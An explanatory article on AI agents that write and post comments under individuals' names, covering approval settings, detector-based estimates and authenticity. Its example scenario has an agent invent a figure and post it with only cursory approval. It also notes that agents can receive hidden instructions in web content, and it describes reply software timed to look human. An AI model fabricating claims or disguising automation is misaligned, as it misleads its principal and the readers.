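# AI Agents That Write Public Comments, Replies and Posts for Individuals: Authenticity, Disclosure and Human Approval

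## What it means for an AI agent to write a person's public comments

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as finding a post on a social network and replying to it, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text to its user. By late 2026, OpenAI, Meta and xAI all offered agents that work for one individual and can act through that individual's own accounts. Such an agent can write public text, such as a comment under a stranger's post or a submission to a government consultation. The individual, whose name appears on the text, is the agent's principal. The principal's public engagement is the comments, replies, posts and submissions that other people can read. AI ghostwriting is the practice of publishing these as a named person's words when AI wrote all or most of the text.

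Politicians and chief executives have long paid people to write in their names. An AI agent makes ghostwriting cheap enough for almost anyone and reduces the named person's work to a few seconds, or sometimes to nothing. Two remedies recur in the rules that companies, platforms and lawmakers have written. One is disclosure, which means telling readers that AI wrote a text or that an AI agent is replying to them. The other is per-item approval, which means a person decides whether to publish or reject each text before it appears. Per-item approval usually comes with the idea that a person who approves a comment remains its author and is responsible for it. How convincing that idea is depends on what the person does in producing the comment.

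### One reply, step by step

Suppose Helen Marsh manages a warehouse in Leeds, and her AI agent has access to her email, calendar and account on a professional network. Tom Reid, a former colleague, posts that his company has moved its warehouse to a four-day week and that picking errors have fallen. An hour later, a reply appears under Helen's name and photograph: "We tried this in 2023. Errors went up for the first six weeks, then dropped below where they started. How long was your trial?"

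The agent chose to reply to Tom's post. Helen had told it in the spring to keep her visible among people in logistics, so she set the general policy, but she had not seen the post or asked for a reply. Companies advertise this kind of initiative. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that dots, the company's personal agents, "find ways to help before you ask".

Next the agent searched Helen's mail for context about her and found a message from November 2023 about a four-day trial in which errors "went up at first". Helen had decided months earlier which accounts to connect, but the agent decided which of several thousand messages mattered that morning. Real products also keep knowledge of the person from one task to the next. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that a dot starts with what ChatGPT already remembers about its user and then learns how that user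 likes to work.

The agent then wrote the draft in short sentences with a question at the end, because Helen writes that way. The old email had no figure for how long the errors lasted, so the agent guessed "six weeks".

Helen read the first line of the proposed reply on her phone while waiting for a lift, then pressed the button to approve it. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the writer approved a real email in a similar way, clicking "Details" to read the exact text and then "Allow" to send it. The message arrived seconds later. A hurried user could presumably have skipped "Details" and approved the email without reading the exact text.

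The agent then submitted the reply through Helen's login without any further choice by her. She could delete it afterward, but if Tom had already read it, she could not undo that. In *Approvals, security, and privacy*, xAI warns users of its agent, Grok Bot, that an approval controls the proposed action and "does not reverse work already completed".

Tom then replied, asking what Helen had done about the six bad weeks. His question was about a claim that Helen never made and may not have noticed. The agent can draft another reply for her to approve, or continue the conversation on its own if her earlier permission covers that. Tom's question can't extend that permission, at least in Grok Bot, where text from an email or a web page "doesn't count as your request". Incoming text is also risky because a stranger can hide instructions to the agent in it. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in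 to websites for you* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that its protections against hidden instructions on web pages reduce this risk but do not remove it.

### Five cases

Helen's reply shows one of at least five ways AI text can end up under a person's name. People arguing about AI comments misunderstand each other when they have different ways in mind.

1. *Edited draft.* Helen reads Tom's post and types to a chatbot: "errors rose at first in our trial, then fell, ask him how long his was". The chatbot writes a paragraph. She cuts a sentence, changes a word and posts it.
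2. *Approved draft.* The agent picks Tom's post and writes the reply, and Helen approves it before it appears, as in the story above.
3. *Standing permission.* Helen authorises the agent once to reply to people in her trade. It posts under Tom's announcement, and under thirty others that week, without showing her any of the texts.
4. *Campaign letter.* A trade association wants more overnight parking for lorries. Its AI writes a letter to the regulator, and Helen, who likes the idea, agrees to put her name to it.
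5. *Falsely attributed comment.* A consultant takes Helen's name and address from a mailing list and files a comment with the regulator in her name. She has never heard of the proposal.

The differences come down to who chose the topic, who held the opinion, who wrote the words and who pressed the button.

| Case | Chose the topic | Held the opinion | Wrote the words | Pressed the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
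| Edited draft | The person | The person | AI, then the person | The person |
| Approved draft | The agent | The person, if she read the draft and agrees | The agent | The person |
| Standing permission | The agent, within a general instruction | Unknown, since nobody asked her | The agent | The agent |
| Campaign letter | The organisation | The organisation, and the supporter as far as she agrees | The organisation's AI | The supporter, or the organisation with her consent |
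| Falsely attributed comment | Whoever files it | Not the named person, except by luck | Whoever files it, often with AI | Whoever files it |

A person who asks an agent to edit her draft had something to say before any text existed, whereas a person who approves a draft the agent wrote may find out what she thinks about four-day weeks by reading it. Her agreement can be sincere, but the opinion came from the agent.

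A campaign letter and a falsely attributed comment can be identical word for word. They differ only in whether the named person consented, which a regulator cannot tell from the text. Both can be used for astroturfing, which is organised activity made to look like independent public support. Campaign letters are not astroturfing if the association behind them states openly that it wrote them and that its members signed them.

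### What the agents of late 2026 may post, and when they ask

Often a single setting determines whether a person approves each AI-written reply or the software posts replies automatically. CommSlayer, a company whose software answers comments on Facebook and Instagram for businesses, recently told customers that it had switched off automatic AI replies to comments after Meta objected to "automations that mimic human activity". The software had limited its replies to under 40 per cent of all comments and waited a random time of up to twenty minutes before posting. The vendor describes this as caution, but the delay would also make the timing look human. Now the software drafts replies in advance, and a member of staff who opens a comment finds the answer already there and, in the vendor's words, can "just hit send". The AI still writes the reply, and the staff member contributes one click.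 Some platforms set their own conditions for such tools. X's *Developer Guidelines*, for example, require X's prior approval for AI-generated replies.

Personal agents have a much wider reach than a reply tool. OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026 and opened them to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan on 2 December. Its launch post, *Introducing dots*, has a section headed "Dots are an extension of you". A dot can reach a person's accounts through connected apps, of which there are more than 4,000 according to the post's Japanese edition, *dots のご紹介* (2026). It also has its own browser, where it has been able to sign in to websites with saved logins since 2 December. According to Xcelcor, the user approves the login and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires. The browser may matter more than the apps for public comments, because it can use a discussion site without a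 special connection. Approving a login is also much less specific than approving a comment.

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four general permission levels for connected apps. Under "Always ask", ChatGPT asks before it reads or changes anything. The second level lets it read freely but requires it to ask before making changes. The third approves low-risk actions automatically, while riskier ones may lead to a confirmation request or a refusal. Under "Allow all actions", ChatGPT performs any action the app supports without asking. OpenAI attaches a risk warning to this last level and leaves it out of the standard account-wide menu, though it may be available for an individual app or account. OpenAI lists sending a comment or an email among the actions that can, but don't always, require additional review. Depending on the app and the setting, a user may therefore see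 every comment before it is sent or none of them.

Dots have further controls. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists Custom Rules, in which users state their preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. KBY Technologies' *ChatGPT's Dots Reach Plus and the UK* explains that a user can tell a dot to draft emails but always check before sending them, and that a dot doing background research cannot send email or change anything in the user's apps. For steps such as changing a password or moving money, the dot hands control back to the person. Shopping has the strictest controls. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) says the buyer reviews the items, sees the total, picks the card and approves with a security check such as a fingerprint. The permissions for comments are looser, which is odd because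 a comment is harder to undo than a purchase, which can usually be returned.

Meta's agent, Muse, came out on 8 September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says it "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". Muse, too, combines per-item approval with standing permission. It requires approval for more sensitive actions and lets lower-risk tasks go ahead if the user has authorised them before, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Gear Live (2026) gives sending mail and buying something as examples of sensitive actions, and adds that users set how much access each connected app gets. These examples don't settle whether a public comment counts as sensitive. The question matters for Meta in particular because Muse reportedly connects to Facebook and Instagram (*Meta Introduces Muse, an A.I. Agent That Can Send Your Emails*,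 from the news aggregator AInauten).

Muse also shows that the word "approve" has become ambiguous, since it can refer to a check by software. A second program, the Sentinel, runs beside the agent, and Meta promises that nothing Muse does reaches the internet "unless the Sentinel approves it", as quoted by Gear Live. SiliconANGLE reports that Muse cannot override the Sentinel. This is a useful security measure, but the Sentinel may approve a comment that the principal has not approved.

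Grok Bot has a similar reviewer, and xAI describes the handover between software and person in more detail than the others. A program called Auto Review examines each action before the bot takes it. xAI states that most actions "run on their own". When an action needs the user's consent, a card shows the proposed operation and its inputs. "Allow once" permits only that action, while "Always allow" also saves a rule that lets similar actions run unprompted from then on. In the terms of the five cases, both buttons make the current text an approved draft, but "Always allow" also gives standing permission for texts that don't exist yet, when the user has only the current one to look at.

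Users can also write such rules directly, up to twenty that allow an action and twenty that make the bot ask first. xAI's sample wording for an action is "reply to emails for me". If two rules conflict, the bot asks first. If nobody answers a card from background work within thirty minutes, it expires and the bot does nothing. Users can also switch off Auto Review, which lets the bot act without any prior check. xAI recommends requiring approval for publishing, sending, purchasing and deletion, but leaves the choice to the user.

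Tighter approval rules are technically possible. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* says that the company's agent, Work, stops for approval before anything that "creates, modifies, sends, posts, or deletes" in an external system. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that the agents it sells to businesses need human approval by default for actions that change something, but whoever builds the agent can alter that. An outsider who knows which product someone used therefore knows very little about how a given comment was produced. Two people can use the same agent with different levels of approval, and one person's level can change after they press "Always allow".

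### Four questions about one comment

Complaints about AI comments tend to mix up four questions: whether the text is true, whether it expresses the person's view, whether the person wrote it, and whether readers were told how it was written. Helen's reply to Tom does badly on all four, in different ways.

The reply is mostly true. The trial took place and the errors rose and then fell, but the figure of six weeks has no basis. Suppose Helen thinks the trial was a failure because the overtime bill cancelled out the savings. Then the reply misleads Tom about what she believes, even where its facts are right. Tom thinks he is talking to an old colleague and has no way of knowing that she did not write the reply.

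The four depend little on each other. If the network labels the reply "AI-generated", Tom has been told, but the six-week figure is still wrong. If Helen types every word herself but misremembers the trial, she is fully the writer and the claim is still false. If she dictates her real opinion and a chatbot tidies the grammar, the text may be true and its substance entirely hers, even though the chatbot chose most of the words and Tom doesn't know it was involved. Many people would see no harm in this last case, and anyone who does is objecting to something other than a false claim about warehouses.

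Per-item approval mainly helps ensure that a comment is true and reflects the person's view. It gives Helen a chance to catch the six weeks and the missing overtime bill, if she reads to the end and remembers 2023 well enough. It doesn't change who composed the sentences or let Tom know that an agent did. Disclosure lets Tom know, but it doesn't correct any errors.

None of the four catches astroturfing. A thousand lorry drivers might each receive a different AI-written letter about overnight parking, agree with every word, and send it with a line disclosing that AI helped. Each letter would be accurate and sincere, but the official who opens them may still conclude that a thousand people each decided to write on their own, when in fact one association organised the letters. The official couldn't discover this by reading any single letter, because the false impression is about how the letters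 came to be sent together.

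## How much public engagement AI writes

Almost every estimate of how much public text AI writes depends on an AI-text detector, software that uses a text's wording to estimate whether AI produced it. One widely reported set of figures comes from Pangram, which sells such a detector. In *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*, its chief executive, Spero (2026), reported that Pangram had flagged more than 40 per cent of LinkedIn posts over 250 words as fully AI-generated. A Pangram chart in The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* shows a figure of 30 per cent for posts of 50 to 250 words.

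The sample consists of what some users of Pangram's Chrome extension saw while browsing. The extension labels posts as they scroll, and these users agreed to share the results. Between April and June 2026 they supplied 1,002,627 distinct posts and comments from LinkedIn, Medium, Substack, X and Reddit, all longer than 50 words. The detector flagged 13.8 per cent as fully AI-generated. LinkedIn accounted for a third of the items and 62 per cent of those flagged, which implies that about 26 per cent of everything scanned there was flagged. That is lower than the chart's rates for both short and long LinkedIn posts, perhaps because the chart leaves out comments.

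In *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, Spero told 404 Media that the figures are probably a "lower bound", because people who install a detector are more likely to block or mute accounts that post AI text. But people whose feeds are full of AI posts also have more reason to install a detector, which could bias the figures upward. Pangram has a commercial interest in people worrying about AI text, but an independent test supports its accuracy. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on human and AI texts of many lengths and topics, and Pangram almost never mistook one for the other. The test dates from August 2025, so it doesn't cover the models people use now.

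GPTZero, a rival vendor with a similar browser tool, got similar results. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) analysed scans of 43 million posts from February to October 2026. From July onward, GPTZero flagged 18 per cent of posts on five social networks as AI and about 3 per cent as a mixture. The table shows the share each company's detector flagged as AI, from April to June for Pangram and from July to October for GPTZero.

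| Network | Pangram, 50–250 words | Pangram, over 250 words | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% | 42% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% | – |
| Facebook | – | – | 25% |
| X | 9% | 29% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% | – |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% | about 5% |
| YouTube | – | – | about 5% |

LinkedIn, where people post under their real names and job titles, has by far the highest rate of AI writing in both data sets. Spero says one might have expected more AI on casual and anonymous platforms. The rate also varies with post length. GPTZero flagged 38 per cent of posts between 1,000 and 2,000 characters, about twice its overall rate.

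The result depends heavily on the choice of posts and detector. In its *LinkedIn AI Content Study*, Originality.ai, a third vendor, classified 81.2 per cent of 5,000 public LinkedIn posts from July 2026 as "Likely AI". The posts covered nine topics and were at least 100 words long. The company had reported 53.7 per cent in January, but according to PPC Land that figure was for 3,368 posts from 99 influential profiles, so the difference isn't evidence of growth. Pangram's 41 per cent seems the most reliable figure for long LinkedIn posts, because it has the larger sample and its detector did well in an outside test.

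Academic researchers have also found a large rise in AI writing on LinkedIn. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, scored 995,629 public posts from June 2025 to February 2026 with EditLens, an open detector that Pangram helped to develop. EditLens scores each post from 0 to 1 for how heavily AI wrote or edited it. The recent posts scored 0.91 standard deviations higher than a sample from 2012 to 2022. There is little sign of a further rise within the nine months among people who posted regularly, since 6,616 of them raised their average score by at least 0.1 and 6,314 lowered theirs by as much. The highest-scoring fifth of authors posted 5.3 times on average, against 3.9 for the lowest fifth, so the share of posts written with AI is probably larger than the share of people who use it.

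### Replies and comments

Replies seem to contain less AI text than posts, at least among those long enough to measure. In Spero's data, people wrote 98.1 per cent of Reddit replies, while the detector flagged 11.6 per cent of the posts that start a Reddit discussion. When Pangram compared texts of similar length, Reddit posts were still 5.25 times as likely as replies to be AI-generated. LinkedIn posts were 1.35 times as likely as comments to be AI-generated, but at equal length comments were slightly more likely to be, so LinkedIn comments look more human than posts mainly because they are shorter.

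Earlier work on Reddit found little AI text in most communities. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, collected 38 million comments from 51 Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024. They analysed only the 9 million with at least 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), and counted a comment as AI only when the detector gave a probability of at least 99 per cent. The monthly share of AI comments peaked at 8.46 per cent in a forum for teenagers, 7.69 per cent in one for men's fashion advice and 6.33 per cent in one for science questions. In the politics forum, the share never exceeded 1.28 per cent. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern on LinkedIn, where 1.6 per cent of posts by the heaviest AI users were about politics, compared with 5.9 per cent of posts by the lightest. People may be less inclined to have AI write a political argument than a science answer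 or a career update.

A low score on Reddit can also mean that the detector missed the AI text. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found almost identical detector scores for 2021–22 and 2024–25, but it also tested its detectors on text known to be AI-generated. Fast-DetectGPT, which La Cava and colleagues had used, did not reliably detect AI comments. A second detector, Binoculars, detected comments by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 much better than those by DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2. La Cava and colleagues reduced this problem by using only long comments, which excluded three quarters of the comments.

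### From flags to an estimate

The share of texts that a detector flags is not the share that AI wrote. A detector's sensitivity is the proportion of AI texts that it flags, and its specificity is the proportion of human texts that it correctly leaves alone. If AI wrote a share p of the texts, the flagged share q has two parts, the AI texts it catches and the human texts it flags by mistake:

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

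Solving for p gives the correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests under the name Rogan–Gladen:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a detector flags 30 per cent of posts and has 95 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity, the estimated share of AI-written posts is (0.30 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.29 / 0.94, or about 0.31. With 80 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity, it is 0.25 / 0.75, or about 0.33. The estimates are close even though the second detector is much worse, because the AI posts it misses partly offset the human posts it wrongly flags. Errors of this size would not change the overall conclusion about LinkedIn.

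Error rates matter far more on Reddit, where Pangram classed only 1.9 per cent of replies as anything other than human. With the first pair of error rates, the corrected share is about 1 per cent, so roughly half of the flagged replies would be wrongly flagged. With the second pair, the formula gives minus 4 per cent, which is impossible. Those rates can't be right for this sample, since a detector with them would have flagged 5 per cent of replies even if people had written them all. Pangram puts its own false positive rate, the share of human texts it wrongly flags, at 0.01 per cent. If that holds for Reddit replies, nearly all the flags are right and the true share is about 2 per cent or somewhat more.

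The correction is therefore only as accurate as the error rates used in it, and these vary with the kind of text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, dealt with this by running detectors on web pages from before 2022. People wrote nearly all of those pages, so most flags on them must be mistakes. They combined these pages with test sets of known AI text and let the error rates vary by language, length and type of website. They estimated that 24 per cent of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with an uncertainty range of 22.9 to 24.4 per cent. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

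Pew Research Center (2026) also ran one detector on almost half a million English web pages. Visokay and colleagues object that Pew reported the flagged share without correcting it. The vendors' figures for social media are also flagged shares. None of these web figures can be used to estimate how many comments AI writes, but they show that AI text was still spreading quickly in 2026.

### One flag against one person

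A detector that is good enough for a survey can still be poor evidence against an individual commenter. Suppose AI writes 5 per cent of the comments on a site, and the detector has 95 per cent sensitivity and a 1 per cent false positive rate. Out of 10,000 comments, AI wrote 500, and the detector flags 475 of them. People wrote the other 9,500, and it flags 95 of those. So 95 of the 570 flags, or one in six, are wrong.

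In a survey, a researcher can subtract the expected 95 mistakes, a sixth of the 570 flags, from the total. But the flags alone don't show which 95 people were wrongly flagged. A flag's reliability also depends on how common AI-written comments are where the comment appeared. The same detector would be wrong in only about one flag in forty if AI wrote 30 per cent of the comments, but in more than half if AI wrote 1 per cent.

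Jabarian and Imas propose that anyone who acts on a detector's results should first decide what rate of false accusations is tolerable. Pangram was the only detector they tested that could keep false positives to 0.5 per cent without losing much of its ability to catch AI text. Even at that rate, if AI wrote 5 per cent of comments, one flag in eleven would be wrong. At the 0.01 per cent false positive rate that Pangram reports for its own detector, about one flag in 500 would be wrong. A flag would then be a much stronger basis for suspicion, provided the rate holds for the kind of text and writer in question. Editors already screen submissions with detectors, and Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reports on writers who say they were falsely accused and don't know what triggered the result.

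### Where detectors are weakest

The reply Helen's agent wrote to Tom has 24 words, so Pangram and Wu et al. would both have excluded it. They left out texts under 50 words because such short texts are hard to classify. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram's accuracy "largely holds up" below 50 words, while the other detectors became less dependable.

Tests on social media posts give more reason for caution. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) measured the probability that a detector scores a random AI post above a random human one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Binoculars, without special training, scored 0.67 on single posts. Detectors that the researchers trained on their own data reached 0.97, but the best of these fell to 0.72 on posts from real bot accounts. Detectors can evidently do much worse on what bots actually post than on the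 kind of AI text they were trained on.

AI-edited text complicates these estimates because detectors can misclassify it and studies differ on whether to count it as AI text. In its developers' tests, EditLens classified text as human, AI-edited or AI-generated with 90 per cent accuracy. Visokay and colleagues count text that AI only revised as AI text, whereas Pangram's headline figures cover only fully AI-generated text. If someone dictates an opinion and a chatbot tidies the grammar, one study may count the post as AI and another may not. Pangram flagged 23.9 per cent of long articles on X as fully AI-generated and another 22.9 per cent as mixed or AI-assisted, so counting both groups would nearly double the result.

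The evidence on how accurately detectors judge people writing in a second language is older and thinner. *When Detection Fails* (2025) cites a 2023 paper by Weixin Liang and colleagues titled "GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers". Results from 2023 detectors may not apply to those of 2026, but even a detector with a low average error rate could have a high one for this group. On LinkedIn, Wu and colleagues found higher average AI scores for authors in Brazil, Pakistan and India than for those in the United States and Britain. People may use AI more when they write in a second language, or the detector may give higher scores to text they wrote themselves. The averages by country can't distinguish between these explanations.

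Error rates may also differ between other groups. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) applied an old detector, built for GPT-2 text, to 59,947 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9 per cent of posts by users who were probably autistic and 1.5 per cent of the others. The gap is small, and the paper acknowledges that AI could have written some of the posts.

### Could 90 per cent of replies be AI?

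A user who says that AI writes 90 per cent of replies is claiming far more than anyone has measured. Pangram's detector classed only 1.9 per cent of Reddit replies over 50 words as AI or mixed, so it would have to miss about 98 per cent of the AI text for the claim to be true of those replies. For X, GPTZero would have to miss about 85 per cent. Detectors do miss some kinds of AI text, but misses on that scale would be hard to reconcile with the independent test of Pangram.

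The claim is harder to dismiss for replies of a sentence or two, where the measurements are weakest, or for one person's notifications. An account with a large following may attract automated replies that most users never see, and a network-wide average would hide this. But personal impressions are also unreliable, because irritating replies are easier to remember and, as Wu and colleagues note, readers are bad at telling AI text from human text. Anyone who treats every bland compliment as AI will overcount, because people write bland compliments too.

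### What the wording cannot reveal

Even a perfect detector would show only whether AI wrote a post, not whether an agent published it. Pangram's 40 per cent is therefore not the share of long LinkedIn posts that agents published. LinkedIn itself had a "Write with AI" button, and plenty of people presumably paste in chatbot text by hand. An agent can also publish a paragraph that its user typed, which a detector would correctly class as human.

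Approving a draft without changing it leaves no trace in the text. The 24 words to Tom would be identical if Helen had studied them for ten minutes, approved them after reading the first line, or given the agent standing permission in the spring and never seen them. Text that a person has revised may sometimes score as a mixture of human and AI writing.

Evidence of automation has to come from behaviour, such as how often an account posts and how quickly it replies. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* therefore treats finding AI-run accounts as a separate task from finding AI text. Platforms see far more of this behaviour than outsiders do, and LinkedIn says it blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts a day, according to Fortune (2026). But software can disguise its timing, as CommSlayer does with random delays of up to twenty minutes.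 When Helen approves a comment in her agent's own app, the record of her approval presumably stays with the company that runs the agent, while the network receives only the finished comment.

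## What readers infer from a personal comment, and what an AI label changes

Tom sees only the finished reply under Helen's name. He infers that she agreed to say this, believes it, and found his post interesting enough to stop and write. People tend to call a comment authentic when inferences like these are right. Any one of them can be wrong while the others are right, so "authentic" has at least three senses.

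### Three senses of authenticity

A comment can be authentic in three senses. The first is that the named person exists and consented to its publication. The second is that the view it expresses is that person's own. The third is that they themselves read what they were answering, thought about it and spent time on a reply.

| Case | Real person who consented | Her view | Her attention and effort |
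|---|---|---|---|
| Edited draft | Yes | Yes | Yes, though less than writing it all herself |
| Approved draft | Yes | If she read it and agrees | A few seconds |
| Standing permission | To the agent's posting, but not to this text | Unknown | None on this text |
| Campaign letter | Yes | As far as she agrees with it | Enough to read and sign |
| Falsely attributed comment | No | Only by luck | None |

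The edited draft passes all three tests. The approved reply to Tom passes the first but fails the second if Helen really thinks the trial was a failure. It also does badly on effort, because Tom assumes Helen read his post, and she didn't.

A comment can also express a person's view without their consent or effort. If Helen happens to favour the proposal, the consultant's falsely attributed comment states her opinion correctly, but she never consented to it or thought about it. Such mismatches also occur without AI. An employee who spends an evening praising a company policy she privately dislikes has consented and worked hard, but she doesn't hold the view she expresses. A driver who writes a heartfelt post under an invented name supplies the view and the effort, but the named person doesn't exist.

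Most people can see why consent and sincerity matter, but it is less obvious why anyone should care whether Helen spent ten minutes on a comment if she means what it says.

### Why effort carries information

In the economic theory of signalling, which goes back to a 1973 paper by Michael Spence, an action reveals something about the people who take it when only some people find it worth the effort or expense.

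In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, 10 per cent care about overnight parking for lorries. Those who care would spend up to half an hour to be heard, and everyone else would spend up to one minute. A thoughtful comment takes ten minutes to write, so only the 1,000 who care write one, and an official who opens any comment can be sure that its author cares. If everyone then gets an agent that writes and posts comments without taking any of their time, commenting becomes worthwhile even for people who would spend only a minute on it, so all 10,000 comment. The chance that a given comment comes from someone who cares is now 10 per cent, which is what the official would have guessed without opening it.

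More generally, let a be the share of concerned people who comment and b the share of everyone else who does. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the author of a comment cares:

P(cares | comment) = 0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9b)

With a = 1 and b = 0, the probability is 1. When a and b are equal, it is 0.1, whether everybody comments or only one person in fifty. A comment is informative because the two groups comment at different rates, and the effort of writing matters because it keeps b low. One-click approval probably falls between these cases. If everyone who cares approves a draft, and 20 per cent of the others approve one just because the button is there, the probability is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.18), or about 36 per cent.

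The model covers only what readers can infer from the fact that someone commented. A comment may also contain a good argument or a fact about a lay-by that the official didn't know, and both are useful whether or not the author cares.

Officials seem to have reasoned roughly this way before AI could write for anyone. In *How Policymakers Evaluate Online versus Offline Constituent Messages*, Chen, Lee and Marble (2018) surveyed local policymakers across the United States, who rated social media messages as substantially less informative than other kinds. Campaign software had by then made it easy to send legislators many messages, and Cluverius (2017) argued in *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* that volume therefore no longer showed how much constituents cared. The Public Affairs Council's *High-Volume Messaging ‘No Longer Works’* reports his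 finding that message volume had no effect on how legislators responded.

The best measurements of what happens when AI makes writing easy come from job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short written proposal with a price. Before AI writing tools spread, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation better to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Tailoring took effort, and effort predicted who would complete the job. After the tools spread, employers were willing to pay far less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted who would complete the job. In a simulated market where written proposals gave employers no information about ability, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often.

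Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site after April 2023, when it gave some members a tool that writes cover letters. The correlation between a tailored letter and a callback from the employer fell by 52 per cent. They found no change in overall hiring or wages, so the simulated 19 per cent is better read as what could happen if the signal were lost completely than as what has already happened.

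Employers want to know how skilled a worker is, while officials want to know how much a commenter cares, so these numbers don't apply to public comments. But people who still write their own comments should worry that tailoring also lost its value in letters written without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't tell which letters had been written with it. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which may favour established workers over newcomers. An official who can no longer learn anything from a careful letter might similarly turn to the people and organisations she already knows.

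### Who gets in when writing is cheap

Contrary to the town model's assumption, not everyone who cares can spare ten minutes and write a decent comment. Some people work nights, write English with difficulty or expect strangers to mock them. Lohmann (1993), in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, showed that political leaders can learn from the size of a protest movement because protesting takes effort, but that they miss some of the information held by people who rationally do nothing.

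Suppose 400 of the 1,000 concerned townspeople lack the time or fluency to write a comment themselves. Without easy drafting, the official receives 600 comments, all from people who care, and undercounts concern by 40 per cent. Easy drafting brings in the missing 400. If it also brings in 5 per cent of the indifferent, she receives 1,450 comments, of which 69 per cent come from people who care, and she overcounts concern by 45 per cent. The two errors are about the same size, but the first excludes people who are short of time or fluency, and she has no way of hearing from them. Easy drafting looks much worse if agents comment without being asked, because b, the share of indifferent people in whose name a comment is sent, then approaches 1.

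Some evidence suggests that AI help brings in hesitant or less fluent writers. On Freelancer.com, Cui and colleagues found that the tool improved tailoring most for workers who had previously tailored their letters least. AI help can also improve a discussion. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, an AI assistant suggested rewordings to people arguing about politics, who could send, edit or ignore them. The suggestions improved conversation quality and made participants more willing to let others express opposing views. However, these people had already joined the conversation and written their own messages before the AI suggested alternatives.

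### Can readers recognise AI help?

Readers mostly can't spot comments that took little effort to write, so they can't correct for them. For *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had two AI models refine six real posts from before 2020. Each of 214 LinkedIn users saw one original and three altered posts, rated them without knowing that AI was involved, and later judged whether a human had written each one without AI. They were right 49 per cent of the time, wrong 38 per cent, and undecided the rest.

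Participants did somewhat better than chance, judging 43 per cent of the altered posts to be AI work, against 22 per cent of the originals. If half the posts on a site had AI help, a reader this accurate would be right about two-thirds of the time when they suspected AI. Telling the model to avoid sounding like AI didn't help, since participants recognised those posts slightly more often than the ones it had only refined.

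Readers are no better at identifying AI writing in longer personal texts. Joos and colleagues cite six experiments by Maurice Jakesch and others, published in 2023, in which more than 4,600 participants could not reliably tell AI-written self-descriptions from human-written ones in professional, hospitality and dating profiles.

### AI tools in a live discussion

Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, tested what happens when people in a conversation can use AI. They put 680 Americans in groups of five on a discussion site resembling Reddit. Each group discussed three topics for ten minutes each: cats versus dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Control groups had no AI. The remaining groups each had one of four AI tools: a chat assistant, conversation starters, feedback on a draft, or three ready-made replies that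 agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral.

The tools seemed to encourage participation. People with the chat assistant or the ready-made replies became more likely to say that AI would make them join online discussions, and the conversation starters spread comments more evenly across the group. Comments averaged 29 words with the chat assistant, compared with 19 in the control groups.

Participants in the chat and conversation-starter groups found other people's comments less informative and of lower quality than the control groups did. Participants also rated up to ten replies to their own comments from 1 to 5. The paper's main text reports lower ratings with every tool except the ready-made replies. But in its regression, which adjusts for age, education and other characteristics, only the conversation starters clearly lowered ratings, by 0.29 points. The 0.18-point drop with the chat assistant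 could be due to chance.

Of the four tools, the ready-made reply is the closest to an approved draft, because AI writes the words and the person picks them. Ratings with that tool were no lower than in the control groups. The tool that did worst supplied only ideas and left the writing to the person. These results are some evidence against the idea that readers dislike replies simply because AI wrote them. But the ratings cover every reply in a group, including those written without the tool, so they can't show how readers judge an AI-written reply on its own.

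Participants also said which members of their group they thought had used AI. In the control groups, where no one had an AI tool and the rules banned outside ones, they still suspected 13.8 per cent of people. In groups with the tools, they suspected between 37.7 and 43.6 per cent, with the highest share in the groups given ready-made replies. They may have recognised the style, assumed that others had the same tool, or both.

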